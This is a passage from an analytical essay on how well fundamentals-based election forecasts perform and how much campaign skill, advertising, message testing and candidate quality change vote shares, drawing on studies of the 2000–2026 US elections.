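The forecasts compare poorly with guessing 50%, though the elections in the table were hard cases because they were so close. But close elections have become normal. From 2000 to 2024, guessing 50% every time would have missed by 1.6 points on average. Abramowitz reports that his three predictors explain 86% of the variation in the popular vote from 1948 to 2016, but much of that variation comes from landslides such as 1964 and 1972. His model is good at distinguishing landslides from close races but much less useful for predicting who will win a close race.

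Every point that one candidate loses goes to the other, so an average error of 2.2 points in a candidate's share means an error of 4.4 points in the margin. The popular-vote margin was smaller than that in five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. In those five, a forecast with an average-sized error in the wrong direction would have picked the wrong winner of the popular vote. The Electoral College makes it harder still to predict who becomes president.

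The other academic forecasts for 2024 were similar. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, which opens a collection of them, reports that the popular-vote forecasts were almost evenly split between Harris and Trump. Five models predicted that Trump would win the Electoral College, and three predicted that Harris would. *The Political Economy Model*, by Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck, gave one of the better forecasts, with Harris at 48%, only 1.2 points off. Tien and Lewis-Beck still put an 11-point spread around their estimate and called the election a horse race.

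### Few elections and many possible equations

A forecaster who fits an equation to postwar presidential elections has fewer than 20 results to learn from and many possible variables to try. The economy could be measured by output, income, unemployment or inflation, over a quarter, a year or a whole term. The forecaster could also include approval, incumbency, terms in office and war. Among 20 variables that have nothing to do with elections, about one will pass the usual 5% test of significance by luck. A forecaster who keeps whichever variables fit best will partly be fitting chance patterns (*overfitting*), and the equation will look more accurate on past elections than it will be on new ones.

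By 2012 Abramowitz had noticed that elections since 1996 were closer than his model predicted, which he attributed to partisan polarization. He added a correction that subtracted 2.76 points from the president's party if a first-term president was running or the president's net approval was positive, and added 2.76 points otherwise. The new equation matched the results of 1996 and 2004 to within 0.2 points, which looked like a large improvement. It then forecast 50.6% for Obama in 2012, and Campbell, in *Recap*, gives the result as 51.9%. The error of 1.3 points was respectable, but when Abramowitz later tested the model without the correction, its error for 2012 was only 0.6 points. He had returned to the simpler version by 2016. With Obama's approval and the growth rate of that year, the corrected equation would have given Clinton 45.5%, which is 5.6 points too low.

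Even the simple version's forecast depends on how T is defined. In 2012, T was 1 only if a first-term president was running. By 2024, it was 1 for any candidate seeking a second consecutive term for their party, which included Harris. The 2012 equation gives her 51.3% with the 2024 definition, the same as the published forecast, and 46.9% with the 2012 definition. She won 49.2%, about halfway between the two. Data from 18 elections could not have settled which definition was right for a vice president who became the nominee in July.

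Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, tried to measure how much uncertainty such choices should add. They argue that most forecasts based on fundamentals leave out three sources of error: the weights in the equation are uncertain, the forecaster might have chosen another equation, and the popular vote is an imperfect guide to the Electoral College result. Their model for elections from 1952 to 2012 allows for all three. With predictors of typical quality, they find that a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the result 19 times in 20, must extend about 7 points either side of a national forecast and 10 points either side of a state forecast. For Clinton in 2016, the national interval would run from 42% to 56%.

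Some forecasters were less overconfident than this suggests. Abramowitz gave Trump about a 66% chance of winning the popular vote in 2016, which is close to what Lauderdale and Linzer's interval implies for a forecast of 51.4%. In January 2012, a bolder forecast from a model based on primary elections put Obama's chance of winning at almost 90%. He won, but one correct forecast is very little evidence that 90% was justified.

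An interval of 7 points either side is very wide for judging the effect of skill. If a brilliant campaign could add 3 points to a candidate's vote, most of these forecasts would still look about as accurate as they do now, so their accuracy can't rule out an effect of that size. The remaining error isn't proof of one, since it also includes bad data and luck.

### Polarization and the punished incumbents of 2024

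Although Abramowitz's correction failed, the idea behind it is plausible. If nearly all Democrats and Republicans vote for their own party whatever happens, a boom or a recession can change fewer votes. His 2012 estimates gave a first-term president an advantage of about 2.5 points in the polarized era, down from 5.2 before it. He also pointed out that the four elections from 1996 to 2008 had the smallest swings of any four consecutive elections in the past century. However, the 2.5-point estimate rests on those four elections, and a version of the model fitted to results up to 2016 still gives the president's party a bonus of nearly 4 points after one term. The evidence suggests that landslides have probably become rarer, but it doesn't establish that the economy matters less to voters whose choice can still change.

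The political scientist Lynn Vavreck reads the fundamentals of the 2016 election differently from Abramowitz. According to Vavreck, the economy and opinions of Obama pointed to a popular-vote victory for Clinton, and party loyalty saved Trump from the heavy defeat that had seemed imminent a few weeks before the election. Both readings are reasonable but point to different winners, and they differ mainly on whether voters hold two terms in office against a party.

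In 2024, governing parties did badly across much of the democratic world. The British Conservatives lost office after 14 years, Japan's governing coalition lost its majority in the lower house, and India's BJP lost its outright majority. South Africa's African National Congress fell below half the vote for the first time since the end of apartheid. These parties have little in common ideologically, and it is unlikely that they all ran bad campaigns in the same year. The most common explanation is high inflation after the pandemic. This is good evidence for a general form of premise 2, since a shared condition seems to have hurt incumbents regardless of who ran their campaigns.

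The incumbent losses of 2024 give less support to the particular models. American output was growing at 2.8% in the second quarter, which added 1.5 points to Harris's forecast in Abramowitz's equation. If voters were angry about prices, growth was the wrong thing to measure. Mexico was also an exception to the pattern, as its governing party won the presidency easily. A shared shock can explain why most incumbents lost votes, but it doesn't by itself explain why some lost far more than others.

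### The midterms of November 2026

The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections. *Prospects for the 2026 Congressional Elections*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, counts losses in 18 of 20 postwar midterms. On 3 November 2026 the Republicans lost by far more than usual. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) puts the House vote at 56% to 42% for the Democrats. By 22 November, PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) had counted at least 258 Democratic seats, and NPR thought the total could reach 260. The Republicans had held 220 of the 435 seats, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House*, so their net loss was between 43 and 45.

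Lewis-Beck and Tien's midterm model uses only the president's net approval and the recent change in disposable income. In *GOP on track for a thumpin'*, the political scientist Seth Masket, who blogs as smotus (2026), published a similar equation that also includes the number of seats the president's party holds. In *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, published in July, he set out what other methods implied. The last forecast in the table is the final one by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, who combines polls with other information.

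| Forecast | Republican seats lost |
|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien, October 2025 | 28 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien's model with February 2026 data | 49 |
| Masket's equation, if incomes grew by 0 to 2% | 36 to 47 |
| Experts' ratings of each race, July 2026 | about 2 |
| Polls of the national House vote, July 2026 | about 12 to 24 |
| Morris's final forecast | about 25 |
| Result | 43 to 45 |

Experts who rate individual races look at the candidates, their money and the local campaigns, and in July they expected almost no change in seats. Two short equations based on the fundamentals leave all of this out, yet they came much closer to the result. In September, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) argued from Trump's approval and the history of midterms that the Democrats would beat expectations, and they did.

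But it is easier to pick the most accurate equation after an election than before it. Lewis-Beck and Tien's model produced two forecasts 21 seats apart within a few months, and The Business Times' *Data points to big Republican losses in 2026 midterms* (2026) was still quoting a forecast of 28 in September. Masket's published equation uses rounded weights, and rounding the weight on seats held could alone move the forecast by about ten seats. Redistricting in several states also changed how votes turned into seats.

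Forecasters easily predicted who would win the House because this time the race wasn't close. In April, The Economist's model gave the Democrats a 19 in 20 chance (Segger 2026, *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections*). Morris's final forecast gave them a 99% chance of winning the House and 79% for the Senate (Morris 2026, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*). Gary King's forecasting project gave them 96% for the House and 78% for the Senate, according to a Greek report, Newsbomb's *Καθηγητής του Harvard*.

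The size of the victory was harder to predict. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) finds that polls understated the Democratic lead in the House vote by 4.7 points. In August, *Election forecast* from FiftyPlusOne, Morris's forecasting site, gave a range of 211 to 253 Democratic seats. The model's range at the same stage in 2018 had been 201 to 264, and the site attributed the narrower range partly to polarization. Democrats won more than 253 seats, a result the 2018 range would have covered. Polarization evidently did not prevent the largest House victory in half a century, though some of the swing probably came from differences in turnout, since Pew also reports much more enthusiasm among Democrats.

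### Skill inside the fundamentals

Presidential approval provides much of these models' predictive power. *The Gamble*, a book on the 2012 election by John Sides and Lynn Vavreck, estimates that changes in economic output alone explain about 40% of the variation in presidential results, while Abramowitz explains 86% by including approval and time in office. Approval partly reflects the economy, but it also depends on what a president does. Sides and Vavreck found that Obama was more popular in early 2012 than expected from economic conditions.

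A campaign manager who arrives in June can do little about the president's approval. The president and his advisers have had years to affect it by choosing popular policies, avoiding scandals and handling crises well. If they raised net approval by 20 points this way, Abramowitz's equation would give them another 2.1 points of the vote, enough to have decided most recent presidential elections. A forecaster would attribute the victory to favourable fundamentals, although political skill produced it. Lewis-Beck and Tien's forecast for 2026 got worse for the Republicans as Trump's approval fell, and his own administration's decisions may have been part of the reason. An adviser, human or AI, who helped a president govern more popularly would improve the forecast for the president's party.

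Abramowitz says that his forecasts also depend on both parties nominating mainstream candidates and running equally effective campaigns. He thinks that poor campaigns probably lost votes for Dukakis in 1988 and Gore in 2000, and in 2016 he expected Trump to fall several points short of the forecast for similar reasons. Trump fell 2.5 points short. An unusual candidate and a disorganized campaign could explain that, but the model misses by about that much in an ordinary year, so one result can't show whether they did. And if most presidential campaigns are about equally good, the model has been tested on very few elections that could show what happens when they aren't.

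## Evenly matched campaigns and close results

A forecast that ignores both campaigns can be accurate for two very different reasons. Campaigns may hardly matter, or each campaign may win many votes and offset the other's gains. The results look the same either way. To see why, write a candidate's share of the vote as

V = F + X − Y + N

Here F is the forecast from the fundamentals, X is what her campaign gains, Y is what her opponent's campaign takes from her, and N is noise, or everything else. If F is 51% and noise adds half a point, she gets 51.5% when neither campaign has any effect. When each campaign is worth 5 points, she gets 51 + 5 − 5 + 0.5, which is also 51.5%. The forecast is off by half a point in both cases, but in the second she would have got 46.5% without her own campaign and 56.5% without her opponent's.

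Cancellation between opposing campaigns doesn't explain the small effects in the field experiments, but it could still apply to whatever those experiments held constant, such as a campaign's overall strategy.

### What an accurate forecast rules out

The forecast error in this model is X − Y + N, so an accurate forecast limits the gap between the two campaigns. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, roughly what the best-known equations achieve, so that about two-thirds of results fall within 2.5 points of the forecast. If the gap and the noise are unrelated, the squares of their standard deviations add up to the square of the total. The gap could then have a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the noise had one of 2 points, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5², but it could not have one of 4 points, which is already more than the total. Defenders of premise 3 can therefore fairly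 say that the better presidential campaign has not usually beaten the worse one by very much.

Even this limit leaves out any effect of skill that the equation counts as an effect of the fundamentals. This will happen if talented politicians tend to wait for a good year before they run.

The gap depends on how much the campaigns differ in skill and how much each step of skill is worth. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that one campaign is three steps better and each step is worth half a point, so returns to skill are flat. It could also mean that the campaign is only a third of a step better and each step is worth 4.5 points, so returns are steep. The forecasts are consistent with either case. Small differences in skill are plausible in presidential campaigns, since every nominee has already won a major party's nomination and can afford experienced staff.

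### When one side advertises more

Advertising offers a partial test, because one side often runs many more advertisements than the other in a given place. But campaigns choose where to advertise, and they may choose places where they would have done well anyway. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, avoided this problem by using the borders between media markets. American regulations assign nearly every county to a single market, and campaigns buy television time for a whole market. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border can therefore see very different amounts of advertising even though no campaign targeted either of them.

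Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis media market, which also covers part of Missouri, a competitive state in the 2008 election. In the 60 days before the election, St. Louis stations aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than 20.

Spenkuch and Toniatti compared thousands of such differences in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, and used audience data to estimate how many advertisements people saw. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about 0.5 percentage points, or only about a quarter of a point of vote share. The design seems sound, because the counties' observable characteristics hardly predicted the differences in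 advertising, and future advertising had no apparent effect on current results.

In 2008, the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that these advertisements together changed about 2.2 million people's decisions. They also estimate that cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have narrowed his lead by only a little over half a million votes, because much of each side's gain offset the other's.

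The effects that cancelled out were still small. If every advertisement works equally well, which their data roughly support, Obama's 45 advertisements would have gained him about half a point of vote share against an opponent who ran none. In the model, X for presidential television advertising is therefore closer to 0.5 than to 5.

John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They counted how many more advertisements one party aired than the other in the last two months, then compared border counties and, more broadly, all counties over time. In presidential races, a lead of 100 airings was associated with 0.158 percentage points more of the vote when they adjusted only for the year, but with 0.018 points when they compared neighbouring counties, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths.

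The table gives their estimates in percentage points of vote share. The last column shows the effect of moving from a very large advertising disadvantage (three standard deviations below the average) to an equally large advantage (three above).

| Office | Lead of 100 airings | Very large disadvantage to very large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 | 0.5 |
| U.S. Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 | 1.0 |
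| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.35 |
| U.S. House | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 | 1.5 |

An advertisement does more for a candidate voters hardly know. In one survey, an average of 47% of people couldn't place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Votes are also cheaper further down the ballot. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimate the cost per vote at about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor.

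The two teams disagree about how advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti used individual registration records to compare Democrats and Republicans who lived close to a market border. They found that advertising changed which party's supporters turned out, by enough to explain most or all of its effect on the result. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw compared border counties and found no such change in turnout. They also reasoned that advertisements that bring out a party's supporters should help its candidates for every office, but found no consistent sign of this. Their data cover more elections, but county averages are cruder than individual records, so the question remains open. The question matters for premise 1 because an experiment that asks people whom they would vote for misses any effect on who turns out.

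Together, the two studies suggest that cancellation hides only small effects of television advertising. They are much less informative about skill, because they measure the effect of more advertising regardless of who made it or how good it was. They also compare places within the same state, where the candidates are the same. A candidate who is far better than her opponent, or has found a far better message, has that advantage on both sides of the border, so the comparison removes it.

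### How a small edge decides who wins

In a winner-takes-all race, how much an effect of half a point or a point matters depends on how likely it is to change the winner. Suppose the fundamentals predict that a candidate will get exactly 50% of the vote, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Without an edge, she wins half the time. An edge of 0.5 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, raises her chance of winning to about 58%, and an edge of 1 point raises it to about 66%.

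The table repeats the calculation for other races.

| Forecast share of the vote | Chance of winning with no edge | With 0.5 points | With 1 point | With 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 66% | 88% |
| 52% | 79% | 84% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% | 98% | 99% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The calculation also complicates premise 2. In an even race, skill matters more when forecasts are more accurate, because luck has less effect on the result. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, an edge of 1 point would raise the chance of winning to 84%. With the wider uncertainty that Lauderdale and Linzer recommend, it would raise the chance to only about 61%. Accurate forecasts make skill less valuable only when they show one candidate well ahead.

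Recent presidential elections have been close enough for advantages of this size to matter. In 2000 the presidency depended on Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly six million (2,912,790 to 2,912,253), according to the FEC's official count, *Federal Elections 2000*. Pavlus, in *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, reports that Bush ran twice as many advertisements there as Gore. Spenkuch told him that with equal advertising Bush would have lost about 2% of the vote relative to Gore, and with it the presidency. The 2% comes from an early version of the research and looks high, since at the published rate it would take a lead of nearly 90 advertisements per adult. But if the published rate also held in 2000, a change of less than one advertisement per adult would have erased the 537-vote margin. Many other changes would also have erased it, including a better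 ballot design in a single county.

In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Pennsylvania by 44,292, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). Hillary Clinton would have won all three states, and the presidency, if about 39,000 of his voters there, in the right proportions, had chosen her instead. They were fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the Americans who voted. A shift of half a percentage point of the vote from Trump to Clinton would have been enough in each state.

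The 2024 election was less close. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* give Trump 312 electoral votes to Kamala Harris's 226. He led by 29,397 votes in Wisconsin, according to state returns republished by the data site Akashic. Harris would also have needed Michigan and Pennsylvania, where he led by about 80,000 and 120,000. Moving half a percentage point of the vote from Trump to Harris in each state would have given her only Wisconsin, but moving a full point would have given her all three and the presidency.

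These margins are known only afterwards, so a campaign can only improve its chances, as in the table. The effect of a small edge is more predictable for a party that fights many races. With an edge of 1 point in 40 even House races, it would expect to win about 26 instead of 20. In 2024 the Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215, so the majority would have changed if three seats had switched parties.

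The same edge would not change who wins a safe seat. Alabama's 1st district elected a Republican in 2024 by 258,619 votes to 70,929, according to *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (2025), from the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives. Another percentage point of the vote would have given the loser about 3,300 more votes, still far too few to win. Three of Alabama's other six districts had no Democrat on the ballot.

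Extra votes also make no difference in safe states in presidential elections. An extra 1% of the votes cast in California in 2016 would have given Clinton about 142,000 more votes, nearly twice Trump's combined lead in the three states that decided the election, but no more electoral votes, because she had already won all of California's. Part of a campaign's skill is therefore choosing where to focus its effort, and an average over all races will understate how much that skill can matter in the few close ones.

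### If rivals can hire the same talent

A defender of premise 3 can accept all of this and still doubt that skill gives a campaign much advantage. If a consultant can add a point to a candidate's vote share, the other side will want an equally good consultant. Both parties spend most on talent in the races they know are close, so X and Y rise together and the gap between them stays near zero. Even if skill has a large effect, any one campaign gains little from it because its rivals soon have the same skill.

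Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found that the two parties' advertising was close to balanced on average for most offices, and that rivals usually matched each other where advertising was heaviest. Known improvements in technique have also been modest. An Obama campaign insider quoted by Spenkuch and Toniatti said that before 2012 the people buying television time always bought it on the same programme. In 2012 the campaign used data to find programmes that persuadable voters watched, and estimated internally that this made its buying about 14% more efficient. If all of a candidate's television advertising is worth half a point of vote share, a 14% improvement adds 0.07 points. In an even race that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, and only until the other party does the same.

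The reply is a good one for campaigns that hire from the same market, but it concerns access to skill and leaves open how much skill can do. Two armies with the same rifles have no advantage over each other, but either would suffer badly if it gave up its rifles. The reply also depends on a rival noticing the advantage, being able to obtain it and having time to use it before the election. If none of these conditions holds, the advantage could last for years.

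Answering the defender would require cases in which one side had a large advantage that the other could not match, for reasons unrelated to either side's chances of winning. The nearest existing cases concern access to voters. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who found that the Republican presidential vote rose by about half a point where local cable networks added Fox News. About 11.6% of the people the channel could have persuaded changed their vote or their decision to vote. The comparable figure for everything the average adult saw from Obama's 2008 television campaign would be around 1%. In Russia, an independent television station persuaded about 7.7% of the people it could have won over to vote for opposition parties.

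Spenkuch and Toniatti also describe an experiment in which an Italian mayor sent voters randomly chosen messages. Messages about his competence raised his support by about 4.1 points, and phone calls worked better than mail. One-sided communication can therefore have a much larger effect than an ordinary advertising campaign, although a year of television news also involves much more exposure than a few dozen advertisements. But these studies compare people who received a channel or a message with people who didn't. None of them varied skill, so an unskilled operator with the same access might have done nearly as well.

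A party could test the effect of skill directly by choosing a set of similar races, giving its best strategists and tools to a random half and its ordinary ones to the rest, and comparing the results with the forecasts. Both halves would need equal funding. If the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the party would need about 200 races for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point at the usual 5% threshold, but only about two dozen to detect a gain of 3 points. Forecasts for single districts are probably less accurate, so the real numbers would be higher, but very steep returns to skill should not be hard to detect.

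The party would then have to repeat the test at the next election to see whether the gain lasted. If opponents had caught up, the defender would be right about the long run, although the party would keep whatever it had done in its two or four years in office. If the gain lasted, the market for talent would not be keeping returns low. The outcome might differ for a tool that only one side can obtain, such as an AI system whose owner refuses to sell it to the other.

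## How much skilled campaigners and candidates differ from ordinary ones

To measure how much better a skilled campaigner does than an ordinary one, researchers need to compare the results of many people who attempted much the same task. Nobody has such data for whole campaigns, but there is good evidence on advertisements and weaker evidence on candidates.

### The spread between advertisements

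*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive of experiments by Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns before they air. Researchers usually see only the experiments someone chose to publish, but this archive also includes those with disappointing results. It covers 146 survey experiments from 2018 and 2020, with 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns and about half a million respondents. Some respondents watched one of a campaign's advertisements, and others watched a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. Most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

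Test results would differ by chance even if every advertisement worked equally well. Hewitt and colleagues therefore separated variation due to sampling error from variation in the true effects. The table gives their estimates for vote choice, in percentage points. "Downballot" races are those for offices below president.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
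|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The article's text puts the first standard deviation at 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct to 1.4.

In absolute terms, the spread in persuasiveness between advertisements is small. A presidential advertisement one standard deviation better than average wins over about three more people in every thousand who have just watched it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's tests of a smaller set of advertisements had suggested a spread of 2 points, but the Swayable estimate for presidential races is much lower and much more precise.

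Advertisements vary widely in persuasiveness relative to the average effect. Across vote choice and favourability, the standard deviation averages 51% of the mean effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one advertisement in six is at least 50% more persuasive than average, and about one in 40 loses votes. All of these advertisements came from campaigns that chose to test them, so the campaigns had probably already dropped their worst ideas.

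### Picking the winner in advance

A campaign could exploit this spread without testing its advertisements if it knew what makes one work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement for features that academics and consultants think important, such as its tone, who delivers the message, which emotions it appeals to and how expensive it looks. They checked whether each feature predicted larger effects in every set of elections for which they had coded it. In 39 such checks, the only consistent predictor was how "pushy" an advertisement was, meaning how forcefully it told viewers what to think or do. Pushier advertisements had larger effects on favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but they showed no such consistent advantage on vote choice.

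Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the features do not explain a meaningful share of the variation. This slightly understates how well the theories did, because the main features together explained 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice in the 2020 downballot races. But to use this, a campaign would have needed to know beforehand which features would matter that year, and most of the features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

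Research on persuasion outside elections has also found few techniques that reliably help. In 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments, the better option usually had only a small advantage (a median correlation of about 0.10). For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of plausible results for a new study included the opposite effect. Taking the audience or the type of message into account hardly made the results more predictable. These studies compare two versions of a message, so the small differences mean that a handbook of good technique would help a writer little, though both versions may be persuasive. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, only six of the ten best-known strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations.

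Experience doesn't seem to give campaigners a reliable feel for which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and more than 21,000 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The laypeople generally expected effects that were too large, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue did no better.

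This is strong evidence that practitioners are bad at choosing among finished messages. It is weaker evidence about how well they write them, since a consultant could write better messages than a layperson and still be unable to tell which of her own is best. People do seem to differ in writing skill. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* finds personal traits that predict how persuasive readers think a person's arguments are, although an argument can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. There is also some evidence that experts predict effects better than laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople about seven messages meant to encourage mask-wearing. But all the groups overestimated the effects, so the experts may have known better how small the effects of messages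 generally are, without knowing which messages would have larger ones.

### Testing ten advertisements and airing one

If nobody can pick the best advertisement by judgement, a campaign can make several and test them. The proportional gain over airing one at random is roughly

gain = s × m × r

Here s is the spread in the advertisements' effects as a share of their average effect, m is how many standard deviations the best advertisement in the batch is above the average, and r is the correlation between the campaign's ranking of the advertisements and their true ranking.

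Suppose a Senate campaign has $2 million for advertising. Hewitt and colleagues assume that an average advertisement wins one net vote for every $200 of airtime, and that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per respondent to test. If the campaign makes one advertisement and spends the rest on airtime, it gains about 9,900 net votes.

Now suppose the campaign makes ten advertisements and shows each to 2,000 people. That costs $200,000 and leaves enough airtime to win 9,000 votes with an average advertisement. The published spread gives s = 0.51, and the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The test is imperfect, and r is about 0.8 if the average effect in the survey is 1.2 points and each measurement has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The gain is then 0.51 × 1.54 × 0.8, or 63%, so the campaign wins about 14,700 votes,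 roughly 4,700 more than without testing.

By the same formula, a consultant whose predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth would add only about 8% by choosing from the same ten. Nearly all the gain comes from paying to test them rather than from judgement.

This example is probably generous. The figure of 51% includes effects on favourability and differences between races. For vote choice among advertisements in the same experiment in 2020, the spread was only 31% to 39% of the average. With a spread of 35%, the tests become less reliable and the gain halves to about 2,400 votes. Hewitt and colleagues must also assume that the advertisements that do best in a survey do best on air. Effects on air seem to be about a hundredth as large, and nobody has tested whether the ranking stays the same. The effect of the survey's best advertisement might, for example, fade sooner than the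 others. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, though academics analysed the data and were free to publish whatever they found.

In a statewide election with two million voters, even the generous figure of 4,700 votes is less than a quarter of a percentage point. That would raise the chance of winning an evenly matched race from 50% to at most 54%.

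A campaign also needs money to benefit from testing. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, testing wins a $1 million campaign about 1,600 extra votes and a $5 million campaign about 15,200. A $500,000 campaign gains almost nothing from the ten-advertisement plan above, because the plan uses two-fifths of its budget. A system that could make and test advertisements at almost no cost would therefore help small campaigns most. If making and testing were free, the $500,000 campaign would win about 4,100 votes instead of 2,400.

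Such a system would still face diminishing returns. The table extends the example to larger batches, again with 2,000 respondents for each advertisement.

| Advertisements tested | Cost of making and testing them | Cost of testing alone | Effect of the chosen one (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 | $2 million | $500,000 | 2.0 |
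| 1,000 | $20 million | $5 million | 2.3 |

Generative AI can cut the cost of making advertisements, but the survey respondents who test them still have to be paid. An AI that could predict people's reactions as accurately as a survey would remove that cost too. Even then, testing a hundred times as many advertisements would improve the chosen one by less than half, if they resembled those people make now. To do much better, the AI would have to write advertisements of a kind not found in the archive.

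Rivals can buy tests as well. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022, and several other companies offer the same service. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. It also reports that the top 10% of advertisements are persuasive regardless of topic. This is weak evidence that some advertisements are better than others, because the top 10% of noisy results would look persuasive even if all the advertisements were equally good.

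### What a better candidate is worth

A scandal can lose a candidate many votes. In 2017 Roy Moore, a Republican, lost a Senate election in Alabama by less than 2 points, a year after Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 28. Several women had accused Moore of sexual misconduct towards them when they were teenagers, which he denied. His defeat shows that a candidate can lose a safe seat, but it was an extreme case, in a special election in a bad year for Republicans, so it doesn't show how many votes an ordinary scandal loses.

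The best-known estimates for ordinary House candidates are "wins above replacement" (WAR) scores, named after a baseball statistic that compares a player with a readily available substitute. *Deconstructing WAR* (2025) explains how the election-analysis site Split Ticket calculates its version. The score is the gap between a House candidate's margin and that of the party's presidential candidate in the same district, minus the gap that a regression would predict, mainly from incumbency and how far the district has recently swung.

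The New York Democrat Ritchie Torres, for example, ran 8 points ahead of Kamala Harris in 2024, which was slightly worse than expected. His district had swung about 22 points towards Trump in four years, and voters who leave a party usually abandon its presidential candidate first. Split Ticket estimates that a new Democratic candidate there would have run 6 points ahead of Harris. Incumbency was worth another 3 points, so Torres was expected to run 9 points ahead.

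These are points of margin, so an incumbent's advantage of 3 points is only 1.5 points of vote share.

### The dispute over moderation

In 2025 analysts used such scores to debate whether moderate candidates do better. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) found that in every cycle from 2018 to 2024, the more moderate a party's congressional caucus was, the better its members did. In 2018 the Blue Dogs, the most moderate Democratic group, beat expectations by 4.8 points of margin and did 5 points better than the Progressive Caucus. For 2024, Third Way (2025), an advocacy group for centrist Democrats, cites Split Ticket scores of +3.6 for the Blue Dogs and about −5 for incumbents endorsed by two left-wing groups.

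In *Moderation is not a silver bullet*, the election forecaster Morris argues that moderation is overrated. He estimates that it could have added 1 to 1.5 points to a Democrat's vote share in 2024 and only about 10% to the chance of winning. He also finds that the benefit has shrunk a lot over 25 years.

Part of the disagreement is about units. The Blue Dogs' 3.6 points of margin are 1.8 points of vote share, not far above Morris's range. In *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*, Morris (2025) objects, partly on other grounds, to a newspaper analysis that put the advantage at about 4 points, or 2 points of vote share if that figure is also a margin. According to The Argument, critics said the analysis included "phantom candidates" who would have lost whatever their ideology. A Split Ticket analyst reworked the data in The Argument to meet such objections, but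 used Split Ticket's own scores, so the result is not an independent check.

Defining "moderate" is a harder problem. When Split Ticket measured moderation by voting record, the link with overperformance almost disappeared for Democrats, though it stayed strong for Republicans. Split Ticket rejects this measure because it ranks Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more moderate than Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House. That is a good reason to distrust voting records, but caucus membership can also mislead, because a shrewd politician in a marginal seat may join the Blue Dogs to help her image. Split Ticket concedes that ideologues may do badly partly because their side picks candidates with terrible political instincts.

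Morris's explanation is similar. In a passage quoted by WelcomeStack, which campaigns for moderates, he suggests that politicians with a moderate reputation take a few well-chosen positions that break with their party and suit their district. Choosing those positions well is a political skill, so some of what these analysts credit to moderation may be due to skill.

### Strong candidates choose their races

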